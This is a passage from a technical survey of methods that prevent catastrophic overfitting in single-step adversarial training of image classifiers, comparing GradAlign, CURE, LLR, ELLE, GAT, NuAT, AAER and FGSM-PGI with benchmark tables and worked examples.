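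Two comparisons isolate the penalty's effect better. Adding it to PGD-2 training at 8/255 lowered clean accuracy from 82.15% to 81.16% and robust accuracy from 48.43% to 47.76%. When Teymourian and colleagues added it to RS-FGSM with λ = 0.2, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly changed (82.40% against 82.61%), and accuracy under AutoAttack was the same to within 0.01 points. At the usual setting, the penalty therefore lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about one point or less.

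The evidence better supports a narrower version of the objection, that a network can be robust with less gradient alignment than the penalty enforces. Sivashankar and Selvam (2021), in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, trained a five-layer network with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 16/255. Robust accuracy kept rising after alignment had dropped considerably. It fell later, between about epochs 20 and 60, then recovered while alignment stayed near zero. It did not fall when they used GradAlign. They conclude that high alignment is probably sufficient to prevent a collapse but not necessary. Their network was far smaller than a ResNet-18, and they tested it on only 1,000 images, so the pattern may not hold for larger networks.

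*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the gradients at successive PGD steps. Early in the attack, the average cosine between them was 0.758 for a network trained at a budget of 0.1 but only 0.198 for one trained at 0.2. These cosines are measured along the path of an attack, so they are not directly comparable with GradAlign's, but they suggest that training at a larger budget can produce robustness without uniformly aligned gradients.

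### Choosing λ

The right penalty strength depends on both the budget and the dataset. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used the following values:

| Data | λ at 4/255 | λ at 8/255 | λ at 12/255 | λ at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 2.00 |
| SVHN | 1.98 | 2.50 | 3.16 | 4.00 |

They searched for the best values at 8/255 and 16/255 and interpolated the others on a logarithmic scale. The search used the test images, so the reported accuracies may be slightly too high.

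In defence of the method, they point out that λ doesn't have to be exact. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, every value they tried from 0.25 to 4 gave at least 26% robust accuracy. With smaller values, some or all runs collapsed, and with larger ones, robustness slowly fell. But this tolerance doesn't extend across datasets. At 8/255, the value for SVHN is more than twelve times the value for CIFAR-10. With a wider network on SVHN, de Jorge and colleagues found no competitive setting at 6/255 or above.

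Teymourian and colleagues added the penalty to RS-FGSM at 8/255 to test how well λ = 0.2 transfers. On CIFAR-100 with PreActResNet-18, it prevented collapse and gave 20.67% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 0.00% for RS-FGSM alone. With WideResNet-28-10, some runs failed, and PGD-10 accuracy averaged 9.96% with a standard deviation of 12 points. On PathMNIST, a medical image dataset, they tried five values from 0.2 to 1.0, and none gave more than 8.65% under PGD-10. They took this to suggest a deeper limitation than poor tuning. But the sweep stopped well below the 2.5 needed on SVHN, so a stronger penalty might still work on PathMNIST.

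Searching for a good λ quickly uses up the time that single-step training saves. Judging by the number of gradients computed, a PGD-10 run takes about as long as five and a half FGSM runs, and a GradAlign run takes about as long as three. Trying two values of λ therefore takes longer than training once with PGD-10.

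## Penalizing curvature and local nonlinearity more cheaply

Andriushchenko and Flammarion hoped that later work would find a penalty that stabilizes training as GradAlign does, but without the slow double backpropagation. ELLE, introduced in 2024, is such a penalty. It compares the loss at three points near the image and needs no input gradients of its own. It builds on two older penalties, CURE (2018) and LLR (2019), which predate the term "catastrophic overfitting". Both were added to the ordinary loss on clean images and were meant as alternatives to adversarial training, not as repairs for FGSM training.

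### CURE

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) developed CURE, short for curvature regularization, after measuring how adversarial training changes curvature. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, they took normally trained networks, trained them for a few more epochs on adversarial examples, and compared H, the matrix of second derivatives, before and after. Its eigenvalues, which give the curvature along different directions, had become much smaller.

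Upward curvature in the loss could shorten the distance an attacker has to move an image to change its label. Suppose the loss has a slope of 1 at the image and must rise by 1 before the label changes. If the loss is straight, the attacker has to move a distance of 1. If it curves upward with a second derivative of 4, a distance of 0.5 is enough, because 0.5 + ½ × 4 × 0.5² = 1. In a collapsed network, the loss instead curves downward and FGSM overshoots the peak. A penalty on squared curvature discourages both upward and downward curvature.

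To find out whether low curvature causes robustness or merely accompanies it, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalized curvature directly. Computing all of H is too expensive, but its product with a direction z follows approximately from two input gradients:

Hz ≈ (∇ₓ L(x + hz) − ∇ₓ L(x)) / h

The step h is deliberately large enough to capture how the slope changes over a useful distance. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the exact second derivatives of its output scores are zero almost everywhere and would miss this change.

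Penalizing every direction equally would require many gradients. CURE uses a single direction, the sign vector of the input gradient scaled to length 1, and penalizes

‖∇ₓ L(x + hz) − ∇ₓ L(x)‖²

The penalty's weight includes the factor 1/h². The average cosine between the input gradient and the direction of greatest curvature was 0.43 in the normally trained network and 0.90 after adversarial training, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions. CURE therefore measures curvature along the FGSM step, whereas GradAlign uses a random point. CURE also penalizes changes in the gradient's length, which do not affect GradAlign's penalty.

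After 20 epochs of fine-tuning with this penalty, a ResNet-18 reached 36.3% accuracy under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. A WideResNet-28-10 reached 41.4%, compared with 45.8%. The penalty takes two backward passes, while a strong attack takes about ten. Croce and Hein later mostly confirmed the robustness of these networks with AutoAttack, measuring 33.70% for the ResNet-18 and 38.50% for the WideResNet-28-10, each less than three points below the original figure.

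### LLR

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured nonlinearity by its worst case. For a perturbation δ, the gap between the loss and its straight-line prediction is

g(δ) = |L(x + δ) − L(x) − δᵀ∇ₓ L(x)|

Their local linearity measure, γ, is the largest value of this gap within the budget. When they trained a WideResNet-28-10 against PGD with one or two steps, γ was around 10 and accuracy under their strongest attack was zero. With four or more steps, γ was around 0.1 and accuracy was about 46%.

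A small γ limits what an attacker can do, since no permitted perturbation can change the loss by more than |δᵀ∇ₓ L(x)| + γ. LLR, the local linearity regularizer, penalizes both parts:

L(x) + λγ + μ|δᵀ∇ₓ L(x)|

Here δ is the perturbation with the largest gap, and λ and μ are weights. Finding it takes an inner search much like PGD:

1. Start from a random perturbation within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the gap with respect to δ. Up to its sign, this is the input gradient at x + δ minus the input gradient at x.
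3. Take a step that increases the gap, and return any entry that exceeds the budget to its edge.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, then use the final δ in the penalty.

The random start is essential because the two gradients are equal at δ = 0, which leaves the search with no direction to follow.

The first penalty term can provide robustness without the second. Cross-entropy loss is never negative, so if it is low at the image and nearly linear around it, it can't slope steeply, because if it rose steeply in one direction, it would fall below zero in the opposite one. More exactly, |δᵀ∇ₓ L(x)| is at most L(x) + γ. Qin and colleagues proved a related bound and tested the first term alone. On CIFAR-10 it gave 49.38% accuracy under their strongest attack, compared with 51.13% for both terms. On ImageNet the second term mattered more, raising accuracy from 41.30% to 47.00%.

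That ImageNet result was LLR's main success. At 4/255, adversarial training with 30 attack steps reached 39.70%, and LLR did better with only two search steps. LLR trained in 7 hours instead of 36 on the same 128 processor cores. On CIFAR-10, LLR's best network reached 52.81% at 8/255, three points above adversarial training with the same architecture, and a later AutoAttack evaluation gave 52.84%. But that network needed 15 search steps per update, so training it still took a lot of compute. With two steps and only the first penalty term, accuracy was 44.50%. It fell to 1.60% with one step, so LLR in its original form does not work as a single-step method.

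Ma, Faghri and colleagues (2020), in *SOAR*, could not reproduce CURE's results with either the released code or their own, and they report that another group failed with LLR. Croce and Hein's tests show only that the released networks were robust, not that others can repeat the training. Qin and colleagues had more success with CURE. Their version, with smooth activation functions and a different training schedule, reached 45.43% accuracy under their strongest attack, compared with the 37.57% they measured for the published network, so the details of training evidently matter a great deal.

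### ELLE

In 2022, *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* proposed a penalty on the linear approximation error designed for single-step training. *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting* (Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues, 2024) then removed the input gradient from the penalty. Its method, ELLE (efficient local linearity enforcement), uses the fact that a linear function's value at a weighted average of two points equals the same weighted average of its values at those points.

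One update works as follows:

1. Compute the FGSM perturbation from the clean image, with a full step of ε.
2. Draw two random points, xₐ and x_b, within the budget around the image.
3. Draw a number α between 0 and 1, and form the mixture x_c = (1 − α)xₐ + αx_b.
4. Compute the loss at all three points and the squared deviation

   E = (L(x_c) − (1 − α)L(xₐ) − αL(x_b))²

5. Add λE to the loss on the FGSM image, and update the weights.

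Evaluating the penalty takes three forward passes. Because E contains no derivatives, the weight update needs only an ordinary backward pass. In Abad Rocamora and colleagues' runs, ELLE took 6.29 minutes, compared with 5.06 for FGSM and 15.89 for GradAlign. However, the three extra points take up memory. In one of Pan and Yao's comparisons, ELLE used 8.85 GB, compared with 4.56 GB for N-FGSM.

Estimating GradAlign's two gradients from loss values would also avoid double backpropagation. But the standard method changes one pixel value at a time, so it would need 6,146 loss evaluations per update for a CIFAR-10 image.

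For example, the one-dimensional loss from the first section, L(δ) = δ − 0.15δ², is −17.6 at the endpoint δ = −8 and −1.6 at the endpoint δ = 8, so the average is −9.6. Mixing the endpoints equally gives δ = 0, where the loss is 0. The deviation is therefore 9.6, and the penalty before weighting is 9.6² = 92.16.

The first section compared this curve with a more dangerous one, 5δ − 0.65δ², which has the same loss at the full FGSM step. All three penalties distinguish them clearly:

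| Quantity, before weighting | δ − 0.15δ² | 5δ − 0.65δ² |
|---|---|---|
| Change in loss at the FGSM step | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| CURE, gradients at 0 and 8 | 5.76 | 108.16 |
| LLR, largest gap | 9.6 | 41.6 |
| ELLE, endpoints −8 and 8, equal mixing | 92.16 | 1,730.56 |

### From three loss values to second derivatives

ELLE's deviation is a measure of curvature. Write v for xₐ − x_b, and expand the loss around the mixture x_c. The endpoint xₐ lies at x_c + αv and x_b at x_c − (1 − α)v, so

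L(xₐ) ≈ L(x_c) + α vᵀ∇L + ½α² vᵀHv

L(x_b) ≈ L(x_c) − (1 − α) vᵀ∇L + ½(1 − α)² vᵀHv

Mixing the two lines with weights 1 − α and α cancels the gradient terms. What remains is

L(x_c) − (1 − α)L(xₐ) − αL(x_b) ≈ −½ α(1 − α) vᵀHv

The error is third order in the distance between the endpoints. The quantity vᵀHv is the second derivative along the line joining them, multiplied by the squared distance. In the example, the second derivative is −0.3 and the distance is 16, so the formula gives ½ × ¼ × 0.3 × 256 = 9.6. The result is exact because the curve is quadratic.

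LLR's gap depends on curvature in the same way. It is approximately ½|δᵀHδ|, so it also equals 9.6 in the table. CURE measures the change in the whole gradient, Hz, including the part perpendicular to z.

The factor α(1 − α) is largest at α = ½ and zero at α = 0 and α = 1, so the example is an extreme case. With random endpoints and random α, the average penalty on the same curve is about 3.3. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tried fixing α at ½, averaging over two draws, and searching for the worst α. During an FGSM run, each of these measures differed from the original by roughly a constant factor, which changing λ can offset.

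The derivation assumes a smooth loss. For a ReLU network, comparing the three loss values still detects a bend between the endpoints, but the bend is a change of slope where linear pieces meet, which a second derivative doesn't describe.

### The three penalties on FGSM training

Abad Rocamora and colleagues also added CURE and LLR to FGSM training, replacing LLR's search with a random point to save time. They trained PreActResNet-18 for 30 epochs on CIFAR-10 and averaged the results over three runs. ELLE-A is a version of ELLE that adapts the penalty's weight.

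| Method | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Clean, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 | Clean, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM + LLR | 42.18% | 75.02% | 16.92% | 42.81% |
| FGSM + CURE | 43.60% | 77.74% | 18.25% | 52.49% |
| FGSM + GradAlign | 44.66% | 80.50% | 17.46% | 44.35% |
| FGSM + ELLE | 42.78% | 80.13% | 18.28% | 59.73% |
| FGSM + ELLE-A | 44.32% | 79.81% | 18.03% | 59.21% |
| PGD-10 training | 46.95% | 79.11% | 24.77% | 59.64% |

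All the penalties prevent the collapse, and their robust accuracies are close. At 16/255, ELLE keeps much more clean accuracy than the others, though GradAlign's clean accuracy has a standard deviation of 15 points across runs. All of them still trail PGD-10 training by more than six points.

### Large budgets

N-FGSM, which needs no penalty, is a harder comparison. The next table gives AutoAttack accuracy on the same short schedule (15 epochs on SVHN).

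| Data and budget | ELLE | ELLE-A | N-FGSM | N-FGSM + ELLE-A | PGD-10 training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 42.78% | 44.32% | 44.81% | 45.05% | 46.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 18.28% | 18.03% | 20.59% | 20.48% | 24.77% |
| CIFAR-10, 26/255 | 11.71% | 12.25% | 10.96% | 12.03% | 14.42% |
| CIFAR-100, 16/255 | 8.94% | 8.93% | 9.98% | 9.78% | 10.86% |
| CIFAR-100, 26/255 | 3.64% | 2.87% | 1.17% | 4.37% | 6.09% |
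| SVHN, 8/255 | 41.77% | 42.55% | 46.45% | 46.70% | 53.00% |
| SVHN, 12/255 | 22.20% | 19.97% | 21.18% | 26.35% | 32.98% |

Where N-FGSM is stable, it is usually more robust than ELLE alone, by more than two points on CIFAR-10 at 16/255 and about four on SVHN at 8/255. Adding ELLE-A to N-FGSM changes little in these cases. The penalty helps where N-FGSM fails, as in some CIFAR-100 runs above 18/255. With WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 at 26/255, adding ELLE-A raised N-FGSM's accuracy from 3.31% to 12.22%.

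But avoiding collapse at such budgets doesn't make a network useful. A CIFAR-10 network that gives every image the same label scores 10%, so 12% at 26/255 is barely better. ELLE-A's 19.97% on SVHN at 12/255 is also close to what a network would score by always choosing the most common digit. The most convincing gain in the table is the five points that ELLE-A adds to N-FGSM on SVHN at 12/255.

On ImageNet with ResNet-50 at 8/255, accuracy under PGD-50-10 was 5.23% for FGSM, 12.40% for ELLE-A and 13.32% for N-FGSM. Combining ELLE-A and N-FGSM raised it to 14.58%, but clean accuracy fell from 43.29% to 38.04%. At 2/255, where training did not collapse, adding the ELLE-A penalty to N-FGSM lowered both clean and robust accuracy by about two points.

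### Long schedules

ELLE has a clearer advantage in long training runs. Abad Rocamora and colleagues use the term "delayed catastrophic overfitting" for a collapse that appears only when training lasts longer or the budget grows. Over 200 epochs, N-FGSM collapsed at budgets above 16/255 on CIFAR-10 and above 6/255 on SVHN. On CIFAR-10 at 18/255, its accuracy under PGD-20 dropped to zero around epoch 30, about when the short schedule would have ended. ELLE did not collapse at any budget on either dataset.

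With WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, the 200-epoch runs ended with the following accuracies under PGD-20:

| Budget | N-FGSM | ELLE |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 41.86% | 39.41% |
| 16/255 | 13.75% | 18.82% |
| 26/255 | 0.00% | 14.25% |

At the standard budget, N-FGSM was still better by more than two points. The researchers then trained PreActResNet-18 for 1,000 epochs at 18/255, 22/255 and 26/255. N-FGSM repeatedly lost and regained its robustness within a few epochs, while ELLE showed only the gradual decline of ordinary robust overfitting.

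### The weight of the penalty

ELLE's regularization weight, λ, is much larger than GradAlign's. On CIFAR-10, Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried values from 100 to 100,000. With 100 and 1,000, training still collapsed at some budgets, while 100,000 prevented collapse but reduced robust accuracy at small budgets. On SVHN, even 10,000 was too weak. They recommend values between 4,000 and 20,000, which they chose using images held out from the training set. The weights are large because the squared deviation they multiply is tiny in a stable network, at most a few ten-thousandths in one run at 8/255. With a weight of 4,000, a squared deviation of 0.0001 adds 0.4 to the loss.

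One value of ELLE's λ worked across budgets on CIFAR-10, whereas GradAlign's weight had to grow more than thirtyfold between 4/255 and 16/255. This may be because, for a given curvature, ELLE's deviation from linearity grows with the square of the budget and its penalty with the fourth power, so doubling the budget makes the penalty 16 times as strong without any change to λ.

ELLE-A turns on the penalty only when local nonlinearity rises sharply. The weight starts at zero and jumps to its maximum whenever E exceeds the mean of all its past values by more than two standard deviations. Otherwise it shrinks by 1% per update, which halves it in about 69 updates. ELLE-A was motivated by the observation that ELLE kept E about ten times lower than FGSM training did, even in the first 15 epochs, before FGSM collapsed. That much linearity seemed unnecessary, which agrees with Sivashankar and Selvam's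 finding that a network can be robust without it.

The lighter penalty raised AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 by 1.5 percentage points. The jumps were more frequent at larger perturbation budgets and less frequent with N-FGSM's noise, so the noise seems to have some of the same effect as the penalty. On the 200-epoch schedule, ELLE-A's final accuracy was lower than ELLE's because it had more robust overfitting.

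A rule triggered by a jump in ELLE's measure also depends on how early the jump comes. In an FGSM run by Teymourian and colleagues, two measures based on gradient alignment began to fall about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated, and ELLE's measure responded later than both. ELLE-A still prevented collapse in the experiments above, but the delay leaves less time to react.

### What random points can miss

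The loss at three collinear points can fit a straight line even when the loss between them does not. Take L(δ) = 3.2δ − 0.05δ³, which is zero at −8, 0 and 8. If ELLE samples these points, its penalty is zero. The FGSM step lands at 8, where the loss is also zero, yet the loss rises to 9.85 at δ = 4.62. Other draws would reveal the peak. For example, endpoints 0 and 8 with equal mixing give a deviation from linearity of 9.6.

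Repeated sampling soon finds such a bend in one dimension, but in an image ELLE has the same weakness as GradAlign's random points. If the loss of a CIFAR-10 image curved only along the FGSM direction, ELLE's average deviation would be about 28,000 times smaller than LLR's gap at the FGSM point. Real collapses are less extreme, and ELLE's measure did spike when FGSM training collapsed, but it could still miss sharp curvature confined to the adversarial direction.

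ELLE lost most of its robustness on SVHN at 12/255 when trained without its FGSM step. Training with only the clean loss and the penalty gave 5.07% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 32.17% for complete ELLE. Abad Rocamora and colleagues concluded that linearity at random points is not enough and that training also needs the adversarial direction. LLR's first term did provide robustness without attacked images, but it penalized nonlinearity at the worst point found by a search.

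SOAR, a second-order penalty from Ma and colleagues that also replaces adversarial training, had a more serious version of this problem. When they measured curvature at random points, the network's accuracy was 90.82% under PGD-20 but only 9.16% under attacks computed on another network, a clear sign of gradient masking. The network assigned almost all probability to its predicted class, which made the gradient, the curvature, and therefore the penalty vanish. Measuring curvature at a point found by a one-step attack removed most of this effect. PGD-20 accuracy was then 56.06%, but one of AutoAttack's four attacks still reduced accuracy to 18.25%.

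One possible remedy for ELLE is to use the FGSM image as one of the two endpoints, which also saves a forward pass. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested this variant, and it prevented collapse on CIFAR-10 with penalty weights of 1,000 and 5,000. But every line this variant checks ends at the FGSM image. They constructed a loss from two flat planes that meet in a crease through that image. Each line to the image stays on one plane, so the penalty is zero everywhere even though the loss is not linear.

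## Keeping predictions consistent and starting from informed perturbations

ELLE and related methods compare the loss at several points near an image. A simpler penalty compares the network's outputs at two points, usually the clean image and the attacked one, and discourages any difference between them. GAT, NuAT and AAER all use versions of this penalty. Other methods change where the attack starts. RS-FGSM and N-FGSM start from uniform noise, while FGSM-PGI, FGSM-UAP and LIET start from perturbations that use information from earlier in training. FGSM-PGI combines an informed start with a consistency penalty, and its ablation measures how much each contributes.

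### GAT

Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, introduced guided adversarial training, or GAT. It uses the squared distance between two output vectors both to compute the attack and to train the network. Write f(x) for the class probabilities that the network assigns to image x. On CIFAR-10, one update works as follows:

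1. Add either ε/2 or −ε/2, chosen at random, to every pixel value.
2. Compute the gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) + λ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖² with respect to the perturbation δ.
3. Take a sign step of size ε and clip the total perturbation to the budget. Call the result x̃.
4. Update the weights to reduce L(θ, x, y) + λ‖f(x̃) − f(x)‖².

The ordinary loss in step 4 applies to the clean image, so the attacked image affects training only through the penalty. In every second batch, the attack leaves out the distance term, which makes the perturbations more varied.

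Suppose the network gives a clean image the probabilities (0.80, 0.15, 0.05), with the first class correct, and the attack changes them to (0.50, 0.40, 0.10). The squared distance is 0.09 + 0.0625 + 0.0025 = 0.155. With λ = 10, the initial value on CIFAR-10, the penalty is 1.55, compared with a clean loss of 0.22. If the attack instead made the network more confident, with probabilities of (0.95, 0.04, 0.01), the penalty would still be 0.36. GAT therefore penalizes a network for classifying attacked images more confidently than clean ones, as collapsed networks do, whereas plain FGSM training rewards this.

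The distance term needs the noise in step 1 because the distance and its gradient are both zero at the clean image, so the term would give the attack no direction. Away from the clean image, the gradient gives more weight to classes whose probabilities have already changed a lot, so the attack pushes further toward a wrong class whose probability is rising. The noise also makes the final perturbation smaller at some pixels. Each pixel value ends up shifted in the direction of the gradient's sign, by ε if the noise there had the same sign and by ε/2 if it had the opposite sign.

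Sriramanan and colleagues argue that the penalty keeps outputs from changing quickly near each image, so the loss stays smooth enough for a single step to work. If the outputs barely changed anywhere within the budget, no attack could change the label. But training measures the change at only one perturbation per image. In a two-class problem, the mild and dangerous loss curves from the first section would receive the same GAT penalty if they had the same clean loss, because they are equal at the full step.

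An ablation with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 separates the attack from the training loss:

| Attack | Training loss | Clean | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT, alternating with ordinary | GAT | 80.49% | 53.08% | 47.30% |
| GAT in every batch | GAT | 80.22% | 51.50% | 46.52% |
| Ordinary | GAT | 80.05% | 51.80% | 44.21% |
| GAT in every batch | Cross-entropy, clean and attacked | 90.21% | 33.57% | 32.29% |
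| Ordinary | Cross-entropy, clean and attacked | 89.24% | 34.23% | 33.16% |

Sriramanan and colleagues conclude that both parts are crucial. The training loss matters far more in this table, since replacing it lowers accuracy under AutoAttack by 15 points and replacing the attack lowers it by three. However, the cross-entropy rows are a weak baseline because half of their loss comes from clean images. RS-FGSM, which trains on attacked images alone, reached 43.12% in the same tests. Compared with RS-FGSM, GAT's training loss adds about one point and its attack adds three more.

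Training was stable at this budget. In six further runs with different random seeds, PGD-100 accuracy stayed between 51.70% and 52.35%.

### NuAT and the nuclear norm

GAT limits changes in the model's outputs for each image separately, and equally in every direction. In *Towards Efficient and Effective Adversarial Training*, Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues argue that this is too strict and reduces accuracy. Their 2021 method, NuAT, instead penalizes the output changes of a whole batch together.

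Put the changes in a matrix D with one row per image and one column per class, using the network's scores before they become probabilities. The nuclear norm ‖D‖* is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which describe how strongly the matrix stretches space along perpendicular directions. For a two-by-two matrix, the squares of the singular values add up to the sum of the squared entries, and their product is the absolute value of the determinant. Therefore

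‖D‖* = √(sum of squared entries + 2|det D|)

The nuclear norm can differ between two sets of score changes that have the same squared distance. Suppose an attack changes the scores of two images by (3, 1) and (1, 3). The squared entries sum to 20, and the singular values are 4 and 2, so the nuclear norm is 6. If both images instead change by (3, 1), the squared entries still sum to 20, but the singular values are √20 and 0, so the nuclear norm is only about 4.47.

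NuAT otherwise follows GAT closely. Its attack starts from the same kind of two-valued noise and takes one step to increase the loss plus λ‖D‖*, omitting the second term in alternate batches. Training then minimizes the loss on the clean images plus λ‖D‖*. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, λ rises steadily from zero to 4.5.

Maximizing the nuclear norm favours attacks that push different images in different directions. Sriramanan and colleagues confirmed this on an ordinary network, where a nuclear-norm attack spread its misclassifications over more classes than an attack that maximized the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. Minimizing the nuclear norm during training concentrates the remaining changes in a few shared directions. The researchers believe this smooths the network only where necessary.

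NuAT reached 49.24% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 47.30% for GAT and 48.75% for PGD-10 training. The gain over GAT may not come from the sharing of directions, because NuAT also measures changes in scores instead of probabilities, and its penalty doubles when the changes double, whereas GAT's quadruples.

Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2021) repeated the GAT ablation for NuAT in their paper's supplementary material. They tested with GAMA, a strong 100-step attack they had introduced with GAT.

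| Attack | Training loss | Clean | PGD-100 | GAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NuAT, alternating with ordinary | NuAT | 81.01% | 52.93% | 49.46% |
| NuAT in every batch | NuAT | 82.46% | 51.90% | 48.37% |
| Ordinary | NuAT | 83.75% | 49.58% | 47.21% |
| NuAT in every batch | Cross-entropy | 90.67% | 31.72% | 31.25% |

Again, the consistency penalty in the training loss matters most. The attack's term may still improve stability. With the training weight fixed at 5, very small attack weights led to catastrophic overfitting, although the ordinary attack in the table did not. Training also failed when both weights were 7 or more. NuAT is less stable on large networks and long schedules. In those cases, Sriramanan and colleagues recommend switching to a two-step attack whenever the clean training loss suddenly drops.

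### AAER and attacks that lower the loss

GAT and NuAT apply their penalties to every batch, including those in which the single-step attack works well. Lin, Yu and Liu (2024), in *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, penalize only the attacks that backfire. They call an attacked image abnormal if its loss is lower after the gradient step than before it:

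L(θ, x + η + δ, y) < L(θ, x + η, y)

Here η is the random start and δ is the step alone. The full FGSM step in the first section's example is abnormal because it lowers the loss by 1.6.

In an RS-FGSM run on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, a few abnormal examples existed well before the collapse. Their number rose 19-fold in epoch 9, when training collapsed, and reached about 66 times its earlier level in epoch 10. During the collapse, robust accuracy fell from its peak to nearly zero within 18 weight updates, while the number of abnormal examples rose from 0 to 70.

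Lin and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a slightly distorted network produces a few abnormal examples, training on them distorts the network further, and the network then produces more of them. To test this, they removed the abnormal examples from training. This delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it, so training on these examples seems to speed up the collapse without being its only cause.

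Their penalty, AAER, has three parts. For a batch of m images, of which n are abnormal, they are:

- the share of abnormal examples, n/m;
- C, the average fall in loss over the abnormal examples;
- S, the amount by which the average squared change in scores is larger for abnormal examples than for normal ones, or zero if it is not larger.

The penalty combines them as

AAER = λ₁ · (n/m) · (λ₂C + λ₃S)

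and training adds it to the usual loss on the attacked images. Suppose one image in a batch of four is abnormal. Its loss falls by 0.3, and its squared score change is 2.0, compared with an average of 0.5 for the other three. With the RS-FGSM settings for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which are λ₁ = 1, λ₂ = 2.5 and λ₃ = 1.5, the penalty is ¼ × (2.5 × 0.3 + 1.5 × 1.5) = 0.75.

If no example is abnormal, n/m is zero and the penalty vanishes. C and S then have no examples to average over. This is not a problem for C, because C times n/m is the total fall in loss divided by m, which is zero here. A program can set S to zero as well. As long as every step raises the loss, a network therefore trains exactly as it would without AAER.

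The ablation used RS-FGSM with AAER on CIFAR-10 at 16/255:

| Parts of the penalty | Clean | PGD-50-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Share only | 75.14% | 0.00% |
| Loss only | 77.22% | 0.00% |
| Scores only | 13.61% | 9.77% |
| Share and loss | 76.19% | 0.00% |
| Share and scores | 56.65% | 23.29% |
| Loss and scores | 16.68% | 12.56% |
| All three | 64.56% | 23.87% |

Only the score term prevents collapse, but using it without the share cuts clean accuracy to nearly the 10% expected from guessing. The share can't prevent collapse alone because it is based on a count, which changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The share instead keeps the penalty small while abnormal examples are rare. The loss term mainly improves clean accuracy, by eight points.

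AAER doesn't depend on a random start. Added to plain FGSM, it gave 46.66% accuracy under PGD-50-10 at 8/255 and 24.12% at 16/255, where plain FGSM had zero. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, it raised RS-FGSM's average AutoAttack accuracy from 7.98% to 21.41%. N-FGSM gains less because it is usually stable already. On CIFAR-10, AAER raised N-FGSM's AutoAttack accuracy from 44.43% to 44.79% at 8/255 and from 19.06% to 20.18% at 16/255. AAER adds about 0.2 seconds to an 11-second epoch.

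The weights need tuning. Across CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Lin and colleagues used values of λ₂ from 1.5 to 8.5 and of λ₃ from 0.15 to 3.25, depending on the budget and the type of start. For RS-FGSM at 16/255, lowering λ₃ from 3.25 to 2.25 caused catastrophic overfitting to return.

### FGSM-PGI and perturbations from earlier in training

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, also noticed that the training attack stops working at the collapse. On CIFAR-10, the rate at which the attack fooled the network dropped sharply around epoch 20 for FGSM and epoch 74 for RS-FGSM, but not for two-step PGD. Two-step PGD is essentially FGSM started from a perturbation that is already adversarial, so they looked for a way to get such a start without computing another gradient.

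FGSM-PGI takes it from perturbations computed earlier in training. It computes the perturbation δ as RS-FGSM does, but starts from a saved perturbation s instead of random noise. The step α is ε in the later comparison by Jia, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW*. There are three versions. FGSM-BP uses perturbations from the previous batch, which belong to other images. FGSM-EP uses the same image's perturbation from the previous epoch, as ATTA does. FGSM-MEP also keeps a running total g of the gradient signs for each image and updates the start after every epoch:

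g ← 0.3g + sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x + s, y))

s ← clip(s + α · sign(g), −ε, ε)

With a factor of 0.3, the newest sign always determines the sign of g, unless the gradient is exactly zero. The newest sign counts for 1, while the earlier signs add up to at most 0.3 + 0.3² + 0.3³ + …, or about 0.43. So although the total is meant to include information from all previous epochs, the formulas as written make FGSM-MEP the same as FGSM-EP. Any difference in their results must come from chance or from details missing from the formulas.

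Reusing perturbations partly filters out unreliable gradient signs. Once a pixel's perturbation reaches the edge of the budget, it stays there if the next gradient has the same sign and returns to zero if the sign changes. Pixels with stable signs therefore get the full perturbation most often. MultiGrad has a similar effect within a single update.

FGSM-PGI also adds a consistency term to the loss on the attacked image:

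L(θ, x + δ, y) + λ‖f(x + δ) − f(x + s)‖²

with λ = 10. Unlike GAT, it compares the attacked image with the start of the attack, and the clean image does not appear in the loss at all. Jia and colleagues explain that this makes the network robust to old and new perturbations alike and smooths it around each image.

They also argue for their starting perturbations with a theoretical bound of ε/√d on the expected length of the perturbation, where d is the number of pixel values. The proof assumes that the attack moves the perturbation by a Euclidean distance of at most ε. But a sign step that moves every value by ε covers √d · ε, or about 55ε on CIFAR-10, so the bound doesn't describe the method in practice.

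### How much comes from the start?

Jia and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for 110 epochs with each type of starting perturbation, both with and without the consistency term. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy for the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy and for the final checkpoint.

| Start | Best, without term | Last, without term | Best, with term | Last, with term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
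| Random noise (RS-FGSM) | 37.07% | 0.00% | 46.80% | 46.80% |
| Previous batch (FGSM-BP) | 43.30% | 42.08% | 47.47% | 47.17% |
| Previous epoch (FGSM-EP) | 43.39% | 42.84% | 47.94% | 46.83% |
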